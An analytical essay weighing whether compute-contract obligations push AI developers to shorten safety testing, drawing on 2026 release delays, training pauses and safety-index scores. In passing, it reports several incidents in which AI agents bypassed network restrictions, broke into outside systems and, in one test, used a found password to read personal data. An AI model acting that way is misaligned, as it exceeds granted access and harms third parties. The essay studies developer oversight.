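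The cancellation came days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had bypassed network restrictions during training. OpenAI would have found it very hard to defend a similar accident involving a model it already knew to overstep its limits. The day after the cancellation, OpenAI and five other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to police themselves. Holding back a model made that promise more believable and may have helped OpenAI avoid stricter rules. OpenAI also had a stock market listing to protect.

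The safety concern may still be valid despite these motives, but OpenAI had financial reasons both for and against release, since an accident could have worried investors as easily as a missed launch. A shortage of computing explains the decision less well, because OpenAI could have responded by raising the price or limiting how much each customer used.

OpenAI's delays to its 2025 open-weight model are a weaker test of financial pressure, because the company planned to give the model away. Altman first moved the release from June to later that summer, attributing the delay to an unexpected research result. On July 11, he postponed it again for more safety tests. He had good reason to be careful, since a developer cannot take back the weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, after publishing them. The second delay lasted less than four weeks and cost OpenAI little or no direct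 revenue.

Meta's delay also came after an accident. According to KTVU, Meta announced on August 5, 2026 that its Muse model had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test by the startup Irregular, because a setup mistake had given the model internet access. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, cited the delay of a Muse model in September while suggesting that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. The delay therefore helped his argument against outside limits. Meta could also cover the cost of the delay with advertising revenue, so the case is weak evidence of what a developer that depends on its next launch would do.

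Some delays predate the large compute contracts. In an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said that Anthropic held back its first Claude model for roughly six months because it wasn't sure how safe the new technology was. A press profile reproduced by Readwise describes a later, much shorter delay, when staff spent almost a week checking whether a model needed stronger safeguards and decided that it didn't. Amodei called even that delay "painful" because of the competition, so he evidently felt pressure to release before Anthropic owed its suppliers much.

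### Limited releases that still earn money

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but offered it only to selected organizations, so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had a similar tool. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog critical of the company, Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June. He thought the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Despite the restriction, an unauthorized group gained access on the day of the announcement.

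Anthropic priced this limited access at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times what it charged for its Opus model, though it also promised up to $100 million in free use. A high price and a short list of customers make sense if a model is dangerous, but equally if it needs more machines than the developer has.

The dates fit both explanations. Anthropic began renting computing from SpaceX in May and ended the restriction in June. Its revenue rose by 145% in the second quarter, while most customers couldn't use Mythos. If other customers were already using every machine, withholding the model cost Anthropic little revenue at the time. But the delay gave competitors months to catch up, so Anthropic mostly sacrificed its lead.

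OpenAI sold GPT-6 Astra widely from September 2026, but the public version refused advanced hacking requests. Vetted security specialists could get access with fewer restrictions through its Daybreak programme. According to *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026), OpenAI kept this arrangement for the next generation, adding filters for some requests while working to admit more specialists.

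This lets OpenAI sell the safer abilities to everyone and the dangerous ones to a few. Landymore reported that when OpenAI's revenue stalled, a spokesman said the company was finding "significant new commercial opportunities in areas like cybersecurity". OpenAI is also preparing models specifically for that market, according to the Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times. A bank has more reason to pay for special access if the ordinary version refuses to look for weaknesses in its systems. The limits may be entirely justified, but they are poor evidence that OpenAI would give up money for safety, because they may bring in more than they cost.

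### Pauses in training

On August 18, 2026, four weeks after disclosing that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. GPT-6 Astra began reaching customers six days after that run resumed. The pause may have delayed the launch slightly, but OpenAI did not miss the autumn market.

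In September, OpenAI stopped all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It must have restarted at least some evaluations before releasing GPT-6.2 in November.

Anthropic had similar accidents. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) describes four models that reached real computer systems during safety tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours, because a testing partner had mistakenly left the internet connection on. One model, working on an impossible task, found a stored password, gained control of an outside system and read someone's personal data. Anthropic suspended some pre-release cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments, which are simulated settings where a model practises tasks for rewards.

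Part of this pause reduced testing. Anthropic had good reason to stop tests that were causing break-ins, but it would have learned less about its models' hacking abilities until the tests resumed.

Just before each of the three pauses, the developer had learned that its systems could break into other people's. Continuing unchanged could have brought lawsuits, regulation and more damage. The pauses show that a serious accident can interrupt training despite the payments due on the machines. They are much weaker evidence of how developers respond to a risk that hasn't yet caused an accident.

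### Anthropic's delay before an accident

Anthropic's delay of its next base model is a better test, because the company says no accident prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection of the model's weights. The delay affects pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei may extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January.

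Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders from the teams that build its models. It has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Moving experienced staff is probably a more convincing sign of sincerity than the January date, because they can't build models while they do safety and security work.

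Tech Trenches pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date, but still argued that the company had moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic had told investors in October that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month. Tech Trenches treats this as the same delay that Amodei announced on November 30, which seems likely because the dates match.

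The delay set Anthropic back only if it was otherwise ready to begin. The company expected SpaceX to finish delivering its rented capacity in December, so a January start might have suited a very large training run anyway. There is no evidence that Anthropic chose the date for this reason, but records of which machines and data were ready in November would help settle the question. Outside evaluators now working inside the company could check those records, though they may not have full access. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argued that developers haven't fully provided the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

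Security is also an unusual kind of safety spending because it directly benefits shareholders. A thief who copied Anthropic's weights could use the model for cyberattacks, but could also take the company's most valuable asset. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the prospectus gave theft as the reason for the delay. Amodei's essay also cited alignment. A month spent protecting the company's own property is weaker evidence of concern for other people than a month spent testing whether a model would help someone attack them.

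Anthropic's stock market listing doesn't explain the delay well, because telling investors about it in October could only have made them more doubtful about growth. But the company also avoided delaying the models those investors could see, releasing Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading. It announced a hold on the general release of new advanced models only after the listing, in the same essay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Amodei described the results as "costly delays".

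Pressure from Anthropic's critics is a more plausible additional motive. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's offices on the day of the listing, and that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company. Rumours of a secret breakthrough in defeating encryption also circulated that weekend, though Anthropic had not confirmed them and some experts thought they were exaggerated.

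A reputation for caution helps Anthropic hire. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that many candidates joined because of one of Anthropic's responsible practices, and that competitors became more interested in a practice when candidates mentioned it. If a six-week delay keeps a few dozen leading researchers from leaving, it may be worth the cost even to someone who cares only about profit.

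The essay also suggests how much delay Anthropic is willing to accept alone. Amodei proposed a law that would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one, but Anthropic itself will try a wait of 14 days. Safety research is exempt, and the company decides what qualifies. The shorter period may be a sensible first experiment, but it would also fit a company that fears losing ground to competitors who don't wait.

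### What a month's delay costs

Since customers keep paying for older models, a month's delay costs only the extra sales that the new model would have brought:

lost revenue = monthly growth in revenue × share of that growth due to the new model × months that sales stay behind

Anthropic's run rate rose from $71 billion to $81 billion in October 2026, so its monthly revenue rose by about $830 million. OpenAI's sales grew by 50% between the second and third quarters, according to Landymore. If they grew steadily to its September run rate of $50 billion, its monthly revenue rose by about $530 million each month.

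| Assumption about a one-month delay | Anthropic loses | OpenAI loses |
|---|---|---|
| The new model adds nothing | $0 | $0 |
| It accounts for half of growth, and sales catch up after one month | $0.4bn | $0.3bn |
| It accounts for half of growth, and sales stay behind for six months | $2.5bn | $1.6bn |
| It accounts for all growth, and sales stay behind for six months | $5.0bn | $3.2bn |

Six months is a reasonable upper limit because newer models replace older ones quickly. The first row is also plausible, since OpenAI's revenue didn't rise after it launched GPT-6.2. Executives have to choose a release date before they know which row applies.

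These estimates assume that no customers leave for good. If 5% of Anthropic's business moved to a competitor for a year, Anthropic would lose another $4 billion. Customers switch quickly, but they also come back. Freedom Bunker described data from OpenRouter, a service that gives businesses access to many companies' models. OpenAI's share of those businesses' combined spending on OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about 20% in January to nearly 60% after GPT-6, then fell to the mid-30s.

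A developer also pays for machines that sit idle during a pause. OpenAI expected to spend about $45 billion on servers in 2026, or $1.7 billion every two weeks. Its August pause must have wasted far less than that, because the machines serving customers kept running and OpenAI could give the others different work.

On the same assumptions, a six-week delay would cost Anthropic between nothing and $7.5 billion. The loss would not begin until the date the new model would have gone on sale, and could be larger if revenue had grown by then. $7.5 billion is about 3% of the money Anthropic had available after its share sale. OpenAI's largest loss from a one-month delay, $3.2 billion, is a similar share of its September reserves. Waiting a month would not cause either company to miss a payment. Repeated delays, or a single delay that made investors doubt a company's growth, could do more damage.

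Anthropic's investors didn't seem worried about the delay. Its shares closed 15.9% higher, at $106.45, on the day Amodei announced it, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That added roughly $190 billion to the company's market value. If even 4% of the rise was due to the announcement, shareholders gained more than the highest estimate of the delay's cost.

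But no one can say how much of the rise the announcement caused. Tech Trenches noted that the index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close that day, which forced funds that copy those indexes to buy the shares. The fall in AI shares after Amodei's September essay is a poor comparison, because he had asked the whole industry to slow down, which threatened everyone's sales. The November announcement came with a limited delay that investors had already read about in the prospectus.

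### OpenAI after it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, its sales had just risen sharply and it had ample reserves, so it could afford the loss.

OpenAI's position then weakened. According to Mynavi News, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was cheaper to use and scored higher on an overall index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. On that index, Fable 5.2 scored 65, Gemini 4 Carbon 60 and GPT-6 Astra about 57. OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62, ahead of Google's model but still behind Anthropic's.

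Both versions of GPT-6.2, Astra and Sol, had a "critical" rating for cybersecurity risk. Astra was also OpenAI's first public model with a "high" rating for AI self-improvement, meaning it could speed up the development of new AI, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI responded with more monitoring and stricter filters.

GPT-6.2 can't explain all of OpenAI's two-month revenue stall, because it was on sale for only the last two weeks. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra could explain some of the earlier weakness, as could falling prices and better models from competitors. By the end of November, OpenAI was earning about $1 billion a month less than its internal outlook. If that gap opened steadily over two months and the cancellation caused all of it, the lost revenue by then would be about $1 billion, though the true figure is probably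 lower.

This sequence could mean that OpenAI was cautious while sales were strong and less cautious once they stalled. It could also mean that OpenAI found a fault in September, fixed it and released a better model in November. One cancelled model and one release aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. OpenAI's response would be more revealing if its staff found a similar fault in its next flagship while the company was still struggling to close its funding round.

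### What a delay can prove

A single delay under financial pressure disproves the claim that fixed payments always prevent delays, but not the claim that they shorten delays on average. Suppose ten models have serious faults. A developer with no fixed payments would spend 90 days fixing each one, while a developer with heavy payments would spend 50. An observer would see the second developer delay all ten launches, each at a real cost, even though its payments had removed 400 days of safety work.

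Publicly known delays are also an unrepresentative sample, because developers have good reasons to announce that they waited and few to announce that they refused a request to wait. Amodei wrote that Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its commercial lead "at many points". thezvi accepted that the company sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, but added that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions.

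The most useful record would show how long safety staff wanted to wait before each launch and how long the developer waited. If OpenAI's researchers asked for seven weeks after GPT-6.1 and got them, finances probably didn't shorten the delay, but if they asked for 20 and got seven, that would be evidence of pressure.

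## Comparing developers with different financial obligations

In mid-2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had heavier financial obligations relative to their revenue and cash than Google, Meta or xAI, yet they took the top two places in a widely reported ranking of AI companies' safety practices. This is the opposite of what we would expect if financial obligations made developers careless about safety.

### Ways to score conduct

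That ranking is the fourth edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the domains they knew, deciding for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F, averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the domain scores.

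Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01, Meta 1.32 and xAI 0.65. Even Anthropic's score is only a C+, and xAI's is an F.

Pre-release testing falls mostly under one domain, Risk Assessment, which makes up a sixth of the overall score, so a developer could cut its testing and lose few points. Other domains cover whistleblowing policies, military contracts and whether a company has endorsed a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. One indicator is whether the company answered the institute's survey.

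The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims, and that poor transparency is hard to tell apart from poor practice. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautioned that the scores don't certify how safely a particular model performs in use. Mistral, a French developer that lets users download and modify its models, came last and objected that the method doesn't suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

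Outsiders can also easily check whether a developer publishes a system card on release day, but a card published on time can describe weak tests. California now requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments by the time they launch a model, so publishing on time will increasingly reflect legal compliance rather than voluntary care.

Whether a developer follows its own safety framework is harder to judge. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. These scores measure companies' promises, not whether the companies keep them. Many of the promises are also too vague to break, such as a statement that a company "may consider" pausing development.

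### Obligation and conduct side by side

OpenAI's reported compute commitments of $750 billion are about 15 times its annual revenue run rate, while the roughly $670 billion that Anthropic must pay if its suppliers deliver is about eight times its own. OpenAI's ratio was probably also higher when the institute collected its evidence. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was $11.56 billion, or $46 billion annualized, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. Even if Anthropic already owed the full $670 billion, its obligations were less than 15 times its annualized revenue, while OpenAI's $665 billion was at least 20 times its revenue at the time.

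The other three ranks are rougher judgements. xAI comes third because it had borrowed heavily for a young company, and Meta comes above Google because it relies more on advertising to cover its bonds and leases.

| Developer | Obligation rank (1 = heaviest) | Conduct rank (1 = best) | Risk Assessment grade | Outside groups named for the model assessed | Publication of safety reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
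| OpenAI | 1 | 2 | C+ | 5 | None for GPT-4.1; on release day for GPT-6.2 |
| Anthropic | 2 | 1 | C+ | 1 | On release day for Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 |
| xAI | 3 | 5 | D- | None | None at launch for Grok 3; six weeks late for Grok 4 |
| Meta | 4 | 4 | D+ | 8 | Published for Muse Spark |
| Google | 5 | 3 | C+ | 3 | Three weeks late for Gemini 2.5 Pro |

A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, from 1 if they are identical to −1 if they are opposite. The correlation between the weight of the five developers' obligations and the quality of their conduct is +0.5, meaning that those with heavier obligations tended to rank higher for conduct. It would be −1 if heavier obligations always led to worse conduct. But 27 of the 120 possible orderings of five developers give a correlation of at least +0.5, so one this high would occur by chance 22.5% of the time.

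The result also depends on the measures chosen. Anthropic leads the Index, but the institute named only one outside tester for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, the UK's AI Security Institute. Ranking conduct by the number of outside testers instead of by Index score gives a correlation of about zero. That count is a crude measure too, since one expert team with three weeks of access may find more problems than eight teams with a day each.

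Measuring obligation by debt alone reverses the result. OpenAI and Anthropic had borrowed far less than the other three developers and scored best, as a simple theory of debt would predict. But debt is a poor explanation for Google's and Meta's lower scores, because both companies can easily repay their lenders.

### Cases that fit and cases that don't

xAI fits the financial explanation best, since it borrowed heavily and scored worst of the five. The experts found no data on whether its model could speed up AI research, and no procedure linking a dangerous test result to a decision about release. However, xAI was already publishing safety information late or not at all before its largest debts.

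Financial pressure does not explain Google's conduct well. In 2025, Google published a model card late. It also changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round of safety tests, although it disclosed and described the changes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released the versions they had tested. Google therefore took a shortcut that two developers with heavy financial commitments avoided, even though it had few financial worries itself.

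Google and OpenAI also both told the institute that the longest continuous access any outside tester had received before a release was more than two weeks but no more than three. If compute contracts had greatly shortened OpenAI's testing, its answer should have been lower than Google's. But both companies reported on themselves, and most testers may have had much shorter access.

On one survey question, however, OpenAI said that outside tests finished only after many of its staff had begun using the model, whereas Meta said it completed them before wide internal use. An early internal release can speed up a company's work without bringing in sales, so competition to develop the next model may explain OpenAI's practice better than its financial obligations do.

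Developers with different finances have retreated from promises to pause development. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated such commitments. Google and Meta did so despite their advertising income.

### Before and after the large contracts

As in the studies of workplace injuries, comparing each developer with its own past removes the effect of lasting differences between developers, such as their founders' views. The previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* came out in December 2025.

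| Developer | Overall score, December 2025 to July 2026 | Risk Assessment grade | Financial change | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.31 to 2.28 | B to C+ | Had signed most of its large contracts during 2025 | First model rated "high" for hacking ability |
| Anthropic | 2.67 to 2.66 | B to C+ | Purchase commitments grew from $55bn at the end of 2025 to about $314bn by autumn 2026 | Removed its pledge to pause; developed Mythos |
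| Google | 2.08 to 2.01 | C+ to C+ | No comparable dependence on outside compute | Added manipulation and misalignment to its framework |
| Meta | 1.10 to 1.32 | D+ in July 2026 | Hyperion deal and $30bn bond sale in October 2025 | New AI leadership, new flagship model and a fuller framework |
| xAI | 1.17 to 0.65 | D to D- | Became part of SpaceX | Sexualized images made with Grok; did not answer the survey |

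The overall scores of OpenAI and Anthropic, the two heavily committed developers, fell by only 0.03 and 0.01. Google is a rough comparison because it faced the same competitors without similar contracts, and its score fell by 0.07. Meta's score rose after it took on more debt and leases, the opposite of what the financial explanation predicts.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's Risk Assessment grades each fell from B to C+, while Google's stayed at C+. This is the best support in the comparison for the financial explanation, because the grades concern testing and fell for the two developers with heavy financial commitments but not for Google.

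Some of the missing tests, such as human uplift trials, are the kind a hurried developer might skip. These trials compare how well people perform a dangerous task with and without a model's help. They take time and need volunteers, so a developer can't finish them sooner just by adding computers. Anthropic ran them for Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7, and OpenAI hasn't mentioned a randomized one since GPT-5. Google reported none for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although an outside laboratory had run one that included the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro.

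Anthropic may have had a good reason to test Opus 4.7 less. The model was less capable than Mythos Preview, which the company had already tested, so another expensive trial might have revealed little. The panel also gained a member between the two editions, and the experts judged different models each time. With so few graders, a two-step change in the grade might not reflect an equally large change in testing.

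The dates also limit the comparison. Anthropic's first very large contracts came before the December edition. In October 2025 it agreed to rent up to a million Google chips, a deal worth tens of billions of dollars according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*. The next month it committed $30 billion to Microsoft, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Commits $30 Billion To Expand Azure Capacity* reported. Its minimum payments to Google and Amazon began only in April and May 2026, according to CNA. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, so the July grades cover only the first weeks of those payments.

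Comparing grades over a longer period favours the heavily committed developers. In the first Index, in 2024, Anthropic received a C, and OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta each received a D+ or lower, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. OpenAI's grade therefore rose while the company was signing contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars. But new laws in California and Europe also gave it more reason to publish what it tested.

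### Why five companies are too few

With five companies, only an almost perfect match between finances and conduct would be convincing. A rank correlation of 0.9 or more occurs by chance in five of the 120 possible orderings, or about 4% of the time, and one of 0.8 or more occurs about 7% of the time.

Accounting for other explanations makes the problem worse. Suppose an economist predicts the five scores from obligations, reputation, governance and product type. The economist can adjust five numbers, a weight for each factor and a starting value, which is enough to match any five scores exactly even if obligations have no effect. More years of data for the same companies help only if the factors change at different times.

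The factors also influence one another. Anthropic's reputation for caution helps it recruit researchers and sell to businesses. Those sales help it raise money from investors and sign long contracts with suppliers, so good conduct may lead to heavier obligations rather than the reverse. Google and Meta don't need outside investors' approval in the same way, and xAI's conduct may reflect Elon Musk's preferences more than its finances.

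Membership in industry bodies is another possible explanation. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the US government. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, had the six highest scores, all at least 66%. Companies that signed in the first round also generally did better than later signatories. The early signatories may have cared more about safety from the start, or had more practice at documenting it. xAI was not among the 16 signatories.

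Documentation also affects the Index. xAI did not answer the institute's survey in 2026, for the first time since the first edition. Its grade fell from C to D for information sharing and from D to F for governance, but only from D to D- for risk assessment. Much of its decline therefore came in domains that depend heavily on disclosure. xAI may also have tested less, but the evidence for that is weaker than its overall score suggests.

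### A study that could separate money from competition

A better study would measure testing directly. For each release, it would record when each test began and ended, how many hours people spent on it, and how long outside testers had access. It would also record which tests safety staff requested, which ones managers cancelled, and every change to the launch date.

The study also needs a measure of financial pressure that changes from month to month:

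pressure = payments due in the next 12 months ÷ money available to make them

Anthropic had $69.8 billion due in the year after September 30, 2026, according to The Standard, and about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its financial pressure, the first figure divided by the second, was therefore 0.53. After its share sales in November, it had about $237 billion, and its pressure fell to 0.29. If financial pressure had been shortening Anthropic's tests, they should get longer after November, provided the models and competitors are similar.

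The share sale is an imperfect experiment because it also exposed Anthropic to quarterly scrutiny from stock market investors. Payment dates set long in advance would provide a better test. Anthropic's commitment to Microsoft, for example, runs until 2033, and its signers could not have known which model would be in testing at each stage. A researcher could compare releases just before large scheduled payments with releases at other times.

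Funding shocks that start outside a developer, such as a general rise in interest rates or the failure of a lender, would also help. A supplier's failure would be harder to interpret, because the developer would lose computing capacity as well as an obligation. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare the result with what happens when computing capacity falls short for another reason, such as a construction delay.

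To allow for better tools and changing risks, the researcher would subtract the change at developers that the shock didn't affect:

effect = change at the affected developer − average change at the others

Suppose human testing falls from 4,000 hours to 3,000 per release at a developer that loses funding, and from 4,000 to 3,800 at the others because of automation. Subtracting the others' 200-hour decline from the affected developer's 1,000-hour decline gives an estimated effect of 800 hours lost, or 20%. This estimate would still be misleading if a rival's launch caused only the affected developer to rush, so the study must also record when each developer learned of rivals' plans.

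The researcher should publish a forecast before seeing the testing records. Otherwise, they could try several measures of debt and conduct and report only the pair that happened to correlate. For example, the researcher might predict that when the financial pressure on a developer doubles, its human testing per release will fall by at least 20% relative to other developers over the next six months. A fall of less than 5% would count against the financial explanation.

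Comparing similar releases from the same developer would make such a study more practical. If the difference in testing time within a pair normally has a standard deviation of six days, about 14 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting a five-day reduction, compared with 63 launches per group for unrelated releases. Several developers could produce that many pairs within a few years, though suitable financial shocks might be rarer.

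Developers hold most of the records needed for this comparison, but in different departments. Safety teams have the test logs, finance teams have the payment schedules and cash forecasts, and senior executives know why a launch date moved. Suppliers and lenders hold copies of the contracts. Outside testers such as METR and Apollo know when their access began and ended, but confidentiality agreements may prevent them from publishing those dates.

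Public filings now provide part of the financial data for Anthropic, SpaceX, Google and Meta, but not for OpenAI. From January 2028, an Illinois law will require large developers to hire independent auditors every year to check whether they follow their safety frameworks. The auditors will have access to unredacted safety documents, and developers must publish a redacted version of each report. But because the law covers compliance with these frameworks, the auditors could find that a test was cut short without learning whether money was the reason, unless developers volunteer their payment schedules and cash forecasts.
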